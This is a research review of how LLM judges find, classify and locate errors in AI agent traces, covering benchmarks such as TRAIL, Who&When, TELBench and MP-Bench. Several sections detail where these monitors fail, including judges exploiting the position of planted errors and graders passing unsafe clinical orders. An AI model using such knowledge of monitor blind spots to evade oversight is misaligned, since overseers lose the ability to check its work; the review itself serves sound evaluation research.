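A detection score gives credit for every "yes" on a hallucinated trace, even when the judge detected the wrong problem or none at all. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where a script handles each request correctly, then plants a single fault in copies of those runs. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the fault left the final reply unchanged. For example, an agent might issue the correct refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

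Mohammadi showed Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model from 2024, only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these invisible faults, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, because the text it read was the same. The model was flagging certain kinds of request whether or not the run had a fault, so subtracting its flag rate on the clean runs leaves zero.

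In other cases, a judge flags something that is in the trace but isn't a hallucination. Badave and colleagues found that their judge often flagged simple repetition, and sometimes labeled an accurate report of a tool failure as a factual hallucination. If the same trace contains a real hallucination elsewhere, the judge's "yes" still counts as correct.

One way to catch this is to score the explanation separately from the verdict. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) does so for judges that compare a correct answer with a flawed one. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives both answers and the type of the planted error, then checks whether the judge's explanation identifies that error. An explanation fails if it points to a different error or says only that one answer is more accurate.

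A judge may also notice a consequence of the error and miss its source. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match from a list of clues. In the first of eight spans, it settled on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking most of the clues. One clue concerned the year the losing player turned professional, but in the seventh span the agent used the year for Zhao Xintong, who had won. Most judges that read the trace without special help flagged only this late contradiction. They correctly detected an error, but fixing the seventh span would still have left the agent with the wrong match.

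Location scores can also be high for the wrong reason, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Xu and Gao studied 311 runs of an agent that plays text games, each with one planted error. Because of how the benchmark's builders had planted the errors, the faulty step was the last one with written reasoning in 310 of the runs. Models fine-tuned on these runs found the faulty step at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was, the fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, fell only about 4 points from 58.8%.

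### Errors behind a correct final answer

Some benchmarks decide whether a trace contains an error by checking its final answer. This takes little effort, but it misses errors that the agent recovered from or that did not matter. In the 2,790 research traces collected for TELBench, annotators marked at least one harmful error in 97.3% of failed runs and in 36.9% of successful ones. They counted an error only if it affected the path to the answer, for instance when the agent treated an unsupported claim as settled. They did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent corrected.

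Errors of this kind can be serious in medicine. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted faults in traces from MedAgentBench, a benchmark where agents look up patient records and place orders. In 38 of these traces, the agent ordered something without first retrieving the laboratory result it was supposed to check, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38.

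Newer judges sometimes catch what such checks miss. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) gives examples from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. In one, the agent confirmed the customer's identity and made all three changes correctly, so the benchmark counted the run as a success. GPT-6 Sol rejected it because the agent had repeatedly sent a message and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbade. Whether that should count as a failure depends on what the evaluation is for, but if the benchmark's verdict is the standard, the rejection is a false alarm.

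AgentHallu has the same weakness because it labels traces by their final answers. A judge loses credit for detection when it flags a real mid-run hallucination in a trace with a correct answer. Some of the traces labeled clean that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 flagged may well have contained one. If so, their detection scores are too low, and the real gap between detection and location is wider than the corrected figures show.

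### Finding the error and missing the verdict

In several studies the order of difficulty reverses, and judges find the right place more reliably than they reach the right verdict. Zhang and Beheshti's *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (August 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on clinical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes came in pairs that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one note and correct in the other. Each model read one note at a time, quoted the evidence it relied on and said whether the note contained an error.

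Random answers would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, got 28.0%. Many models flagged nearly every note. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors but cleared only 7.2% of those without. Getting a pair right requires clearing the note without an error, so the model could get at most 7.2% of pairs right, and it got 4.6%. Its F1 was still among the three highest on the main English test set. A model that always answers "error" gets an F1 of 0.667 on balanced data without getting any pairs right.

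Zhang and Beheshti then looked at the pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. On the main English test set, the evidence that models quoted from the faulty note overlapped with the wrong sentence 69% of the time on average, compared with 12.6% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence from both notes but failed to distinguish the true version from the false one, marking both as wrong.

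This result is limited evidence about location. Zhang and Beheshti measured it only on pairs where the model had already flagged the faulty note, which excludes errors the model missed entirely. They also suggest that the models may have picked the sentence with the diagnosis or treatment because it stands out. The test used single notes, which are much shorter than most agent traces. The one proprietary model they tried, GPT-5 mini, got 42.3% of pairs right on the main English set, well above every open-weight model there.

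Mohammadi's support-desk runs are closer to real traces, and they contain a more extreme example. Llama 3.1 8B, another small model from 2024, flagged all 100 clean runs and 99% of the faulty ones, so its yes-or-no verdict didn't help tell them apart. Yet it named the right step in 74% of the faulty runs. Qwen2.5 14B, when told to check every step, flagged none of the clean runs and named the right step in 72% of the faulty ones. All the runs follow nearly the same six-step script, which makes the faulty step easier to find than in an ordinary trace. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can score well on location without being able to tell faulty runs from clean ones.

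Ghafouri's November 2026 study suggests one reason why a judge can identify an error and still pass the trace. It tested six open-weight judges on 416 traces with planted faults. With the full trace and an instruction to check each step, the judges flagged faulty traces 75 percentage points more often than the clean originals. When they detected a fault, they also named its type fairly well, with a macro-F1 of 0.76 across eight types. The hardest faults to detect were misreported values, such as a laboratory result that didn't match the patient's record, for which the difference in flagging rates was only 45 points.

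Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 verdicts of "safe". In nine of them, the judge had noted that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the trace anyway. Those judges had done the part that should be difficult, comparing a claim with the evidence, but misjudged whether the contradiction was serious enough to make the trace unsafe. Forty verdicts is a small sample, and "unsafe" leaves more room for interpretation than "hallucinated". But any yes-or-no verdict requires the judge to decide how serious a problem must be to count, and a judge can get that wrong even after finding the right line.

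## Why is the type of an error hard to name?

After a judge finds an error, it must still choose the error's type from a list. Clearer definitions would help when an error fits two types equally well, but they would make little difference when the judge has misunderstood what happened in the trace. The published results contain both problems, often mixed together.

### One error can fit several types

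In one TRAIL trace, an agent planned to pass a question to a search agent but then answered it from memory. Annotators gave this single model call two labels, Goal Deviation (straying from the task) and Instruction Non-compliance (doing something other than the task). Madvil and colleagues, who point out the example, argue that both definitions describe the same failure. Yet the taxonomy classes Goal Deviation as a planning error and Instruction Non-compliance as a reasoning error, and the annotators rated the first as high severity and the second as medium.

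Deshpande and colleagues link Goal Deviation to agents that get distracted, for instance by a faulty setup or their own hallucinations, and Instruction Non-compliance to trouble with complex or ambiguous instructions. But a skipped search can look the same in the trace with either cause, so an annotator has to guess why the agent skipped it.

In another of their examples, an agent printed a tool's entire output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters. The annotators chose Context Handling Failure, a category for agents that lose track of information or instructions, but Instruction Non-compliance would fit at least as well. Nearly all the judges tested in 2025 had an F1 of 0.00 on Context Handling Failures, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 0.18. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that these errors require advanced reasoning, but the scores may also be low because some of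 the errors have a label that a reader would not expect.

Some labels are plainly wrong. In another TRAIL trace, an annotator recorded Resource Abuse (wasteful, repeated tool calls) and wrote that the agent kept repeating the same search with an empty query. Madvil and colleagues show that the agent searched twice, with different queries. It simplified the second because an error message had asked for a less specific one. A judge could match this label only by misreading the trace.

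Many traces would need more than one type label even if every label were correct. In the industrial study, 75 of the 154 traces with type labels had at least two types. The most common pairs were procedural with factual (27 traces) and procedural with scope (26). If reviewers had been limited to one label per trace, they would have had to drop 93 of their 247 labels, or 38%, and two careful reviewers could easily have dropped different ones.

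Badave and colleagues avoided this by allowing any combination of types, but their counts don't separate traces with two errors from traces with one error that fits two types. The Chiller 6 trace is the second kind, since a single invented sentence was both procedural and factual.

### Taxonomies sort errors by different properties

An error has a cause and a visible symptom, and it happens at some stage of the agent's work. Taxonomies differ in which of these they name. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a list of 14 ways that teams of agents fail, including some that don't involve hallucination. The table compares MAST with four other lists and shows how each might label the skipped search.

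| Taxonomy | What its types describe | Likely label for the skipped search |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial study, 5 types | What the agent's content conflicts with, such as the data, the required workflow or the agent's role | Procedural, and also factual if the answer is false |
| AgentHallu, 5 categories and 14 subcategories | The activity that went wrong, such as planning, retrieval or tool use | Tool use, for a missing call |
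| Survey of agent hallucinations, 5 types | The stage of the agent's loop: reasoning, execution, perception, memorization or communication | Reasoning or execution |
| TRAIL, more than 20 categories | A mixture of symptoms, causes and faulty components | Goal Deviation and Instruction Non-compliance |
| MAST, 14 modes in 3 groups | Where teamwork fails: the system's design, coordination between agents, or checking of the result | A mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its action |

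These labels are all correct, but a developer who counted "tool-use errors" with AgentHallu's list and "procedural errors" with the industrial list would get different totals, even though many of the same events would appear in both counts.

Symptoms are usually easier to check than causes. An annotator can see that a tool call has malformed arguments, which TRAIL classifies as a Formatting Error. To call something a Context Handling Failure, the annotator must infer that the agent lost track of an instruction rather than ignored it. The survey by Lin and colleagues partly avoids this difficulty by listing eighteen causes, such as an ambiguous request, separately from its five types. But the types still require some inference. An agent that skips a search may have made a bad plan, which is a reasoning hallucination, or failed to carry out a good one, which is an execution hallucination.

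### Do types that need more context cause more trouble?

Badave and colleagues propose that types of hallucination differ in how much a judge must know to recognize them. For a factual hallucination, the judge needs only the step and the correct data. For a referential or logical one, it also needs the earlier observations. For a procedural one, it needs all of this and the prescribed workflow, and for a scope one, it needs each agent's role as well. If needing more context makes a type harder to recognize, judges should do best on factual hallucinations and worst on scope hallucinations.

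But the LLM judge agreed most with the human reviewers on scope and least on logical and referential hallucinations, which were expected to fall in the middle.

In an appendix, Badave and colleagues say that scope and procedural hallucinations need only local evidence, and they treat the results as consistent with their hypothesis. The first claim contradicts the order they set out earlier in the paper. The original prediction failed, and the revised one fits the results only because they changed which types count as local.

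The judge's prompt may explain part of the failure, because it defines two of the types differently from the taxonomy. For example, the taxonomy defines a scope hallucination as an agent acting outside its role, while the prompt defines it as answering a different question or changing the target of the task. A judge can apply the prompt's definition by comparing the question with the answer, without knowing the agent's role.

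The change to the referential type probably made it harder to recognize. The taxonomy covers any reference to something absent from the earlier steps, but the prompt mentions only entities, systems and tools that do not exist. If an agent quotes a reading from a real sensor it never consulted, the claim is referential under the taxonomy but not under the prompt. The prompt also has no separate field for the tools' observations, so the judge may not always have had the evidence it needed.

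Badave and colleagues also trained three small models that read different amounts of context. BERT, which read single steps, ranked a random hallucinated example above a random clean one 61% of the time. A second model, which compared each step with the steps before it, did so 69% of the time, and Longformer, which read whole traces, did so 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Reading the whole trace brought no advantage, although 225 traces are very few to train on. There are no published scores by type for these models, so the results don't test the hypothesis directly.

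The TRAIL results of Deshpande and colleagues don't follow the predicted order either. A judge can usually spot a formatting error from a single step, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had F1 scores of only 0.23 to 0.31 on these errors. A judge has to compare the agent's path with its task to recognize a Goal Deviation, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on those. The difficulty of a type evidently depends on the judge too, since o3 scored only 0.24 on Goal Deviations but was the best judge of Tool Selection Errors, with 0.53 to Gemini's 0.26.

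The hypothesis is more plausible in a weaker form, in which different types of error need different views of the trace but a wider view isn't always harder. Madvil and colleagues describe an agent that had to find two airflow figures in a video and made them up. Checks on the run as a whole caught the poor searching and the repeated failed calls but missed a malformed tool call. Checks on individual calls caught that call but missed the other two. Both kinds of check caught the invented figures. This is only one trace, but it shows why a judge with a single view could be good at identifying some types and poor at others.

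### Rare types and obvious clues

Referential and logical hallucinations were also the rarest types in the industrial study, and the judge recognized only 7 of the 38 cases combined. Their rarity makes the scores less precise, but it doesn't explain why they are so low. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's true success rate tops out at about 41% for each of the two types, while the interval for scope hallucinations starts at 53%.

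Rarity matters more for models that learn types from examples. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to find and name hallucinations in answers about images. Only 486 of the 141,156 hallucinated passages in the training data belonged to the category for misunderstood questions, and the paper attributes the models' poor results on that category to this shortage. The industrial judge had no such training and worked from a prompt that defined all five types, so a shortage of examples in the dataset can't have hurt its results in the same way.

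The judge failed to label 31 referential and logical cases, but in 25 of them it still flagged the trace for another type of error. It had either given the problem a different name or detected a different problem.

Obvious clues may explain better than rarity why some error types are easier to name than others. Badave and colleagues suggest that procedural and factual hallucinations have visible signs, and some TRAIL results support the general idea. Madvil and colleagues report that judges reading the whole trace in one pass sometimes scored a perfect 1.00 on very rare categories such as timeouts. Those scores rest on very few cases, but a timeout normally leaves an error message that identifies it.

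A referential hallucination leaves no such message. To confirm one, a judge has to establish that the thing mentioned appears nowhere in the earlier steps. A skipped step is also an absence, but the industrial judge had the expected answer in its prompt, which could have hinted at what the agent should have done. A proper test would compare errors of the same type with and without an obvious clue, but none of these studies did.

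### People disagree about types too

AgentHallu's annotators agreed less often on an error's category than on whether there was an error, and the people who checked ToolHACE sometimes marked the same words but chose different types. Jin and colleagues report a similar pattern. They asked three people to check 100 examples in which an AI model had marked the hallucinated words and assigned each marked passage one of 12 types. Two checkers each accepted the labels in 80 examples, and the third accepted them in 76. The three pairs of checkers reached the same verdict on 76, 74 and 66 examples, respectively.

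Jin and colleagues report that the checkers typically agreed on whether a passage was hallucinated and sometimes disagreed about its type, but give no separate figures for each. In their example of two types that are hard to tell apart, a wrong number could come from misreading the image or from an arithmetic mistake. The number looks the same either way, but the taxonomy classifies errors by cause.

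The percentages overstate agreement, because all three checkers accepted most of the labels and would often have agreed by chance. The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.25 for the first pair, 0.24 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The checkers agreed little on which labels were bad. The task was demanding, with an average of 4.6 marked passages in each test example.

Badave and colleagues likewise attribute the low agreement on referential and logical hallucinations to real ambiguity, arguing that two qualified reviewers could reasonably disagree. They may be right, but their kappas compare one human label with the LLM judge's label for each trace. Without a second human label, we can't tell an ambiguous case from a mistake by the judge.

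Differences between judges are some evidence that ambiguity isn't the only problem. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on HalLoc, a separate set of image captions with only three broad types of hallucination. The table shows the share of hallucinations each model found and the share it both found and named correctly.

| Type | GPT-5.5: found | GPT-5.5: found and named | Gemini 3 Pro: found | Gemini 3 Pro: found and named |
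|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 85.4% | 84.4% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Attribute | 73.2% | 56.0% | 68.4% | 50.3% |
| Relationship | 64.2% | 31.5% | 51.9% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.5 correctly named about half of the relationship hallucinations it found, and Gemini 3 Pro about nine in ten. Both had the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. However, Gemini found fewer of them, and those may have been the clearest.

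### Would broader types solve the problem?

If judges mainly confuse neighboring error types, merging those types should remove most of their mistakes. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested this on summaries of news and encyclopedia articles. Language models planted one error in a correct summary, such as a wrong name, a wrong date or a reversed cause and effect. The test set has 267 faulty summaries and 252 correct ones, and the judge chooses among six error types and "no error".

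They then merged the seven labels into four. Errors in the wording of a single statement became "semantic", and errors in how sentences connect became "discourse". Information that the article doesn't contain stayed separate, as did "no error". Finally, they reduced the labels to "hallucinated" and "no error". The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label. The figures in parentheses are corrected for guessing in the same way as AgentHallu's scores earlier. Each model saw one worked example first.

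| Model | Seven labels | Four labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64.7% (58.8) | 81.8% (75.7) | 90.0% (80.1) |
| o3 (2025) | 60.8% (54.2) | 74.1% (65.5) | 87.3% (74.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 59.2% (52.4) | 70.9% (61.2) | 89.0% (77.9) |

Merging similar types helped a great deal, even after the correction, so confusion between them was part of the problem. Rahman and colleagues found something similar on TRAVERSE, where two models' labels agreed much better on 10 families of mistakes than on 88 exact categories.

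Discourse errors remained difficult after the merger. GPT-4o named the right category for 51.1% of the 94 discourse errors, o3 for 39.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 14.9%, while all three got at least 85% of the semantic errors right. Bai and colleagues conclude that vague boundaries can't fully explain the low scores, because linguists don't generally regard discourse and semantic errors as ambiguous. The models' individual answers on the discourse errors only partly support this conclusion.

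| Model | Right category | Another error category | "No error" | No recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| o3 | 37 | 37 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 50 | 26 | 4 |

Most of DeepSeek's wrong categories come from labeling co-reference errors as entity errors, which it did for 38 of the 64 co-reference errors. Bai and colleagues had planted these errors by swapping pronouns or by crediting one person with another's actions. The resulting sentence often names the wrong person, so it also fits the description of an entity error. The merger could not remove this confusion because it put co-reference errors under "discourse" and entity errors under "semantic".

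GPT-4o answered "no error" for 18 of the 30 summaries with a reversed cause or order of events. Changing the list of types would not fix these answers, because the model had not detected any error.

Training can teach a model to tell error types apart, at least for planted errors. A small Qwen model that Bai and colleagues trained on 15,660 examples from the same process scored 92.3% with all seven labels and identified every co-reference error. The Qwen model scored 81.5% when DeepSeek-V3.2 planted the errors. On FRANK, a collection of real summaries whose errors people had labeled with the same types, it scored only 38.7%, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o.

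Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a summary in FRANK can have several types of error and the models tended to name just one. Even so, a judge that does very well on planted errors may have learned more about how one team plants them than about how to classify errors in general.

### Careful definitions can help

The best evidence that people can apply a detailed list of error types consistently comes from MAST (Cemri and colleagues). Over several rounds, annotators labeled traces independently, compared their answers and revised the list where they had disagreed. They eventually reached a kappa of 0.88 across the 14 types. TRAVERSE's annotators reached 0.77 on whether a trace contained a mistake at all, though the traces and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

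The annotators who reached this figure had helped settle the definitions, so they shared an understanding that may not be fully written down. A newcomer, or an LLM judge that sees only the written list, could do worse. The high agreement also may not carry over to fine distinctions between types of hallucination, because MAST covers failures in general.

Tying each label to something a reader can check may help with those distinctions. Badave and colleagues suggest requiring annotators to trace every referential claim to a specific earlier step. If no step exists, the error is referential. If the step exists but doesn't support the conclusion, the error is more likely to be logical. Two readers who disagree would then at least know which step to look at.

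## Why is the step where an error began hard to find?

Finding the right step to look at is a separate problem, partly because the location of an error can mean where it appears, where it began, or which words contain it. In the snooker example from TELBench, the error began in the first span, when the agent settled on the wrong match, but appeared only in the seventh. The words that contain it could be a single name or several sentences of reasoning.

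*Fine-MFA* (2026) describes a way of labeling traces in which annotators separately mark the stretch where an error started, the evidence against it, and its effects on later steps. In one illustration, an agent misreads a grade. The source label covers only the misreading, and a separate label connects it to the reasoning and actions that relied on it. Most datasets have only one location label. If that label marks the origin, a judge that identifies a later consequence gets no credit, even though it found a real error.

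### Correcting one step at a time

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Who&When, gives the best-known definition of an error's origin. A mistaken step in a failed run is a "decisive error" if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, everything before it unchanged, and the later steps allowed to adjust. When several steps qualify, the earliest is the origin.

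In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if trace τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(t) be the same trace with the mistake at step *t* corrected:

step *t* is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0

origin = the smallest *t* that is decisive

In an invented example, a user asks a team of agents for a school's average monthly electricity use in 2024. The school used 360 megawatt-hours that year, so the right answer is 30 megawatt-hours.

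| Step | Agent | What it does | Mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for the 2024 total, to be divided by 12 | No |
| 2 | Researcher | Opens the 2023 file and records its total, 300, as the 2024 figure | Yes |
| 3 | Analyst | Divides 300 by 12 and gets 25 | No |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms that the total matches its source without opening the file | Yes |
| 5 | Writer | Reports 25 megawatt-hours a month | No |

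If the researcher had opened the 2024 file, the analyst would have calculated 30 and the run would have succeeded. If the checker had opened the file, it would have seen the wrong year and sent the task back, and the run could still have ended with 30. Steps 2 and 4 are both decisive, so the origin is step 2, the earlier of the two. Steps 3 and 5 also contain wrong numbers, but those agents correctly handled the numbers they received.

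This result depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues have the later actions adjust "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means every later step goes right, so correcting even a trivial early slip would rescue the run, and the decisive error would be the first mistake. *ReCast* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the system runs again from the corrected step and can make new mistakes. Suppose the analyst also divided by 10 instead of 12 every time. Correcting only the file or only the division would then still produce a wrong answer, so the run would have no decisive error despite its two clear mistakes.

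The step marked as the origin also depends on what the annotator counts as a correct step. The plan in step 1 is reasonable, but a more careful planner would have told the researcher to confirm the year. An annotator who expects that much of a planner would call step 1 a mistake and, because it comes first, mark it as the origin.

Even expert labels don't always follow the definition. *AgentRx* (2026) discusses a Who&When trace in which the annotator labeled step 3 as the source of the failure, because a web-browsing agent couldn't reliably open the documents it needed. The agent later recovered, so the problem didn't cause the final failure, and *AgentRx* moved the label. The original annotator seems to have marked the first visible problem.

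### Other rules choose other steps

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the origin of an error as the step at which failure becomes inevitable. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems. If a later agent has the job of catching an early mistake, the run can still recover, so the origin is the step where that agent fails to catch it. In the electricity example, this is the checker's step 4.

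Both rules are sensible, but they lead to different repairs. A developer who follows Zhang and colleagues' rule would work on how the researcher chooses files, while one who follows Chen and colleagues' rule would make the checker open the files.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) proposes measuring each step's effect instead of reasoning about it. The method reruns a trace many times from a given step, without correcting anything, and counts how often the run still fails. But a rerun from an early step also gives every later step another chance. Rerunning the example from step 1 would sometimes lead the researcher to open the right file, so the planner's harmless step would seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step from which a rerun still changes the outcome. In the example, that would be step 4 if the checker sometimes opens the file.

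The example is also difficult because the run fails only when two agents both make mistakes, so testing each step separately makes both look fully responsible. Shah instead averages each step's contribution over different combinations of steps, a calculation known as the Shapley value. In an artificial test with two jointly responsible steps, this method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 and a harmless third step about 0. The method divides the blame instead of naming one origin, and Shah checked it only on artificial cases with known answers.

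### Few people rerun the trace

The definition of a decisive error describes an experiment, but the people and models that apply it usually read the trace and imagine the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a finished trace isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to first measure whether an unchanged rerun reproduces the original, and then run the altered version.

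Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed why that check is needed using 24 saved states from a simulated environment where tools fail at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored byte-identical copies of each state and compared what followed with the original run. The restored run diverged in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the current position in the random number sequence that decided when tools failed. After they restored this position too, all 24 matched.

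The copies always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. None of the divergences changed the final result, and the effect on runs with a real language model is unknown. Still, a researcher who corrected a step and then saw a different continuation could mistake this noise for an effect of the correction. Commercial models are even harder to replay exactly because, as Shah notes, their output can vary at the setting meant to remove randomness.

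Letting a judge rerun parts of a trace to test its suspicions has also helped only a little so far. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the judge's step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### Scores on Who&When

Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours reading logs to label the 184 failures in Who&When. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

In the original tests, when GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only about 8.7%. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, it named the decisive step in 14.2%. People still quote the 53.5% and 14.2% figures together, although they come from different ways of prompting.

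Newer models do much better. The 2026 scores below come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The short traces average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Judge | Year of test | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 2025 | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 2025 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
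| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

The 2025 figures cover the whole dataset, while the 2026 percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long traces. One long trace is therefore worth 3.6 points, so the differences between the newer models mean little. The improvement since GPT-4o is too large to be explained by the small test sets. The 14.2% figure is out of date, but the best of these judges still picks the wrong step in about half of the short traces and more than half of the long ones.

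The agent responsible for an error remains easier to identify than the step where the error began. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long traces. An agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can name the right agent and still choose the wrong step.

### Errors spread, and most searching is harmless

An early mistake is hard to find partly because the agent treats it as fact in later steps. The TELBench team labeled every span that introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalizes an unsupported or mistaken judgment, if it affects the path to the answer. So one bad decision can produce several error spans. The later ones are often easier to spot, because by then the agent has run into evidence that doesn't fit.

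The 2,790 annotated traces behind TELBench come from 465 research tasks, each attempted by three models in two agent frameworks. Two language models proposed error spans in each trace, and two human experts checked the proposals against the evidence. The 1,000 traces in the benchmark average about 12 spans, each covering a stretch of work with one aim, such as finding a source or comparing candidates.

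Most of the searching in these traces does no harm. An agent may try a name, find nothing and move on, or follow a weak lead and later drop it. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* reports that retrieval spans were common but relatively rarely wrong, while errors were much more frequent in spans where the agent made a decision or wrote its final answer. A name that was harmless in a search query can become harmful two spans later, when the agent takes it as settled. The agent may never say that it has done so, so a judge has to notice the change from the way the agent uses the name.

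The next table shows how ordinary judges did when they read the whole trace in one pass. Span F1 gives credit for finding any of the error spans. First-error accuracy gives credit only when the earliest span the judge flags is also the earliest one the annotators marked.

| Judge (tested in 2026) | Span F1, all traces | First error, all traces | First error, 600 easy traces | First error, 400 hard traces |
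|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 14.9% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 15.7% | 20.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% |

(The paper's description of the experiment lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of 4.6.)

Picking one of 12 spans at random would find the first error about 8% of the time, so none of these judges did even twice as well as guessing. A judge can fail by flagging a harmless search before the real error, or by missing the origin and flagging only its consequences. On the hard traces, GPT-5.4 seems to have missed error spans more often than it flagged harmless ones. Its average precision was 53.0%, but its average recall was only 23.5%, so it overlooked most of the error spans. The same paper's DRIFT method, which tracks each claim through the trace, does better.

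Chen and colleagues found direct evidence that early errors are harder to trace to the step where they began in one of their three systems, Magentic-One, where a lead agent directs several specialists. Their judge, apparently based on GPT-4o, identified the right step in 8% of cases when the error began in the first third of the run, 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. They suggest that a bad early plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, after rounds of searching and replanning. In the other two systems, accuracy hardly changed with where the error began.

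Annotators also need a rule for when a search counts as an error. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) counts every repeat of a query that has already failed as a step that contributed to the agent's failure. The TELBench team keeps retries with the same aim in one span and doesn't count a failed search as an error by itself. Five identical failed searches could therefore count as four faulty steps in the first dataset and none in the second.

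Sometimes the trace doesn't contain enough information to find where the error began. Who&When records what each agent wrote but omits some of what it was shown, such as its instructions and the messages it received. If an agent uses a wrong date, a reader can't tell whether the agent invented it or received it. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. When they removed the inputs and the system description from their own traces, the judge's accuracy fell from 30% to 17% at identifying the step and from 66% to 54% at identifying the agent.

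### Does every failure have one origin?

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failed runs have no single right answer to where the error began, contrary to the assumption so far. In one of their examples, two analysts blame different steps because one expects agents to search the web first and the other thinks writing code first is acceptable. Neither has misread the trace, but they have different ideas of how a good run would have gone.

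To measure how common this is, the team had three experts independently read 289 failed runs for a benchmark called MP-Bench. Each expert marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described a better action. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases.

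The reported disagreement rate of up to 60% is most likely a share of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked, not a share of whole runs. The published shares imply that an average pair disagreed on about 56% of those marked steps, which fits the reported rate. The rate would therefore leave out the many steps that nobody marked. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so two of them could agree on the worst step in a run and still disagree this often if one also marked minor slips.

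Annotators seem to agree more when they must choose one step under a stated rule. Before any discussion, TraceElephant's annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the responsible agent or component and 0.64 on the step. Alpha can be read like kappa. TRAVERSE's annotators, who looked for the first mistake, reached a kappa of 0.73. These figures are too high for the choice of origin to be arbitrary. But with an alpha of 0.64, two trained annotators still chose different steps on many runs, and the discussion that followed settled on one label without necessarily showing that the other was wrong.

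The MP-Bench team also claims that benchmarks that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are. They asked each model three times which steps it suspected, ranked the steps by how often the model named them, and compared this ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. Their score, nDCG, is 1 when the rankings match and gives most weight to the top places. These are the results for the first five places.

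| Judge | Long runs (33 steps on average) | Short runs (8 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

All three models did far better than chance, whereas GPT-4o had been close to chance on Who&When. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier poor results came from assuming a single answer, not from weakness in the models.

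That conclusion goes too far. Their comparison changes the models, the traces and the score at once, and a ranking score gives partial credit that an exact match doesn't. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with newer results on Who&When, where GPT-5.6 and the recent Claude models did much better than GPT-4o on the same kind of single-answer label. Much of GPT-4o's failure must therefore have come from the model itself. Long runs also remained difficult on MP-Bench, even with several acceptable answers.

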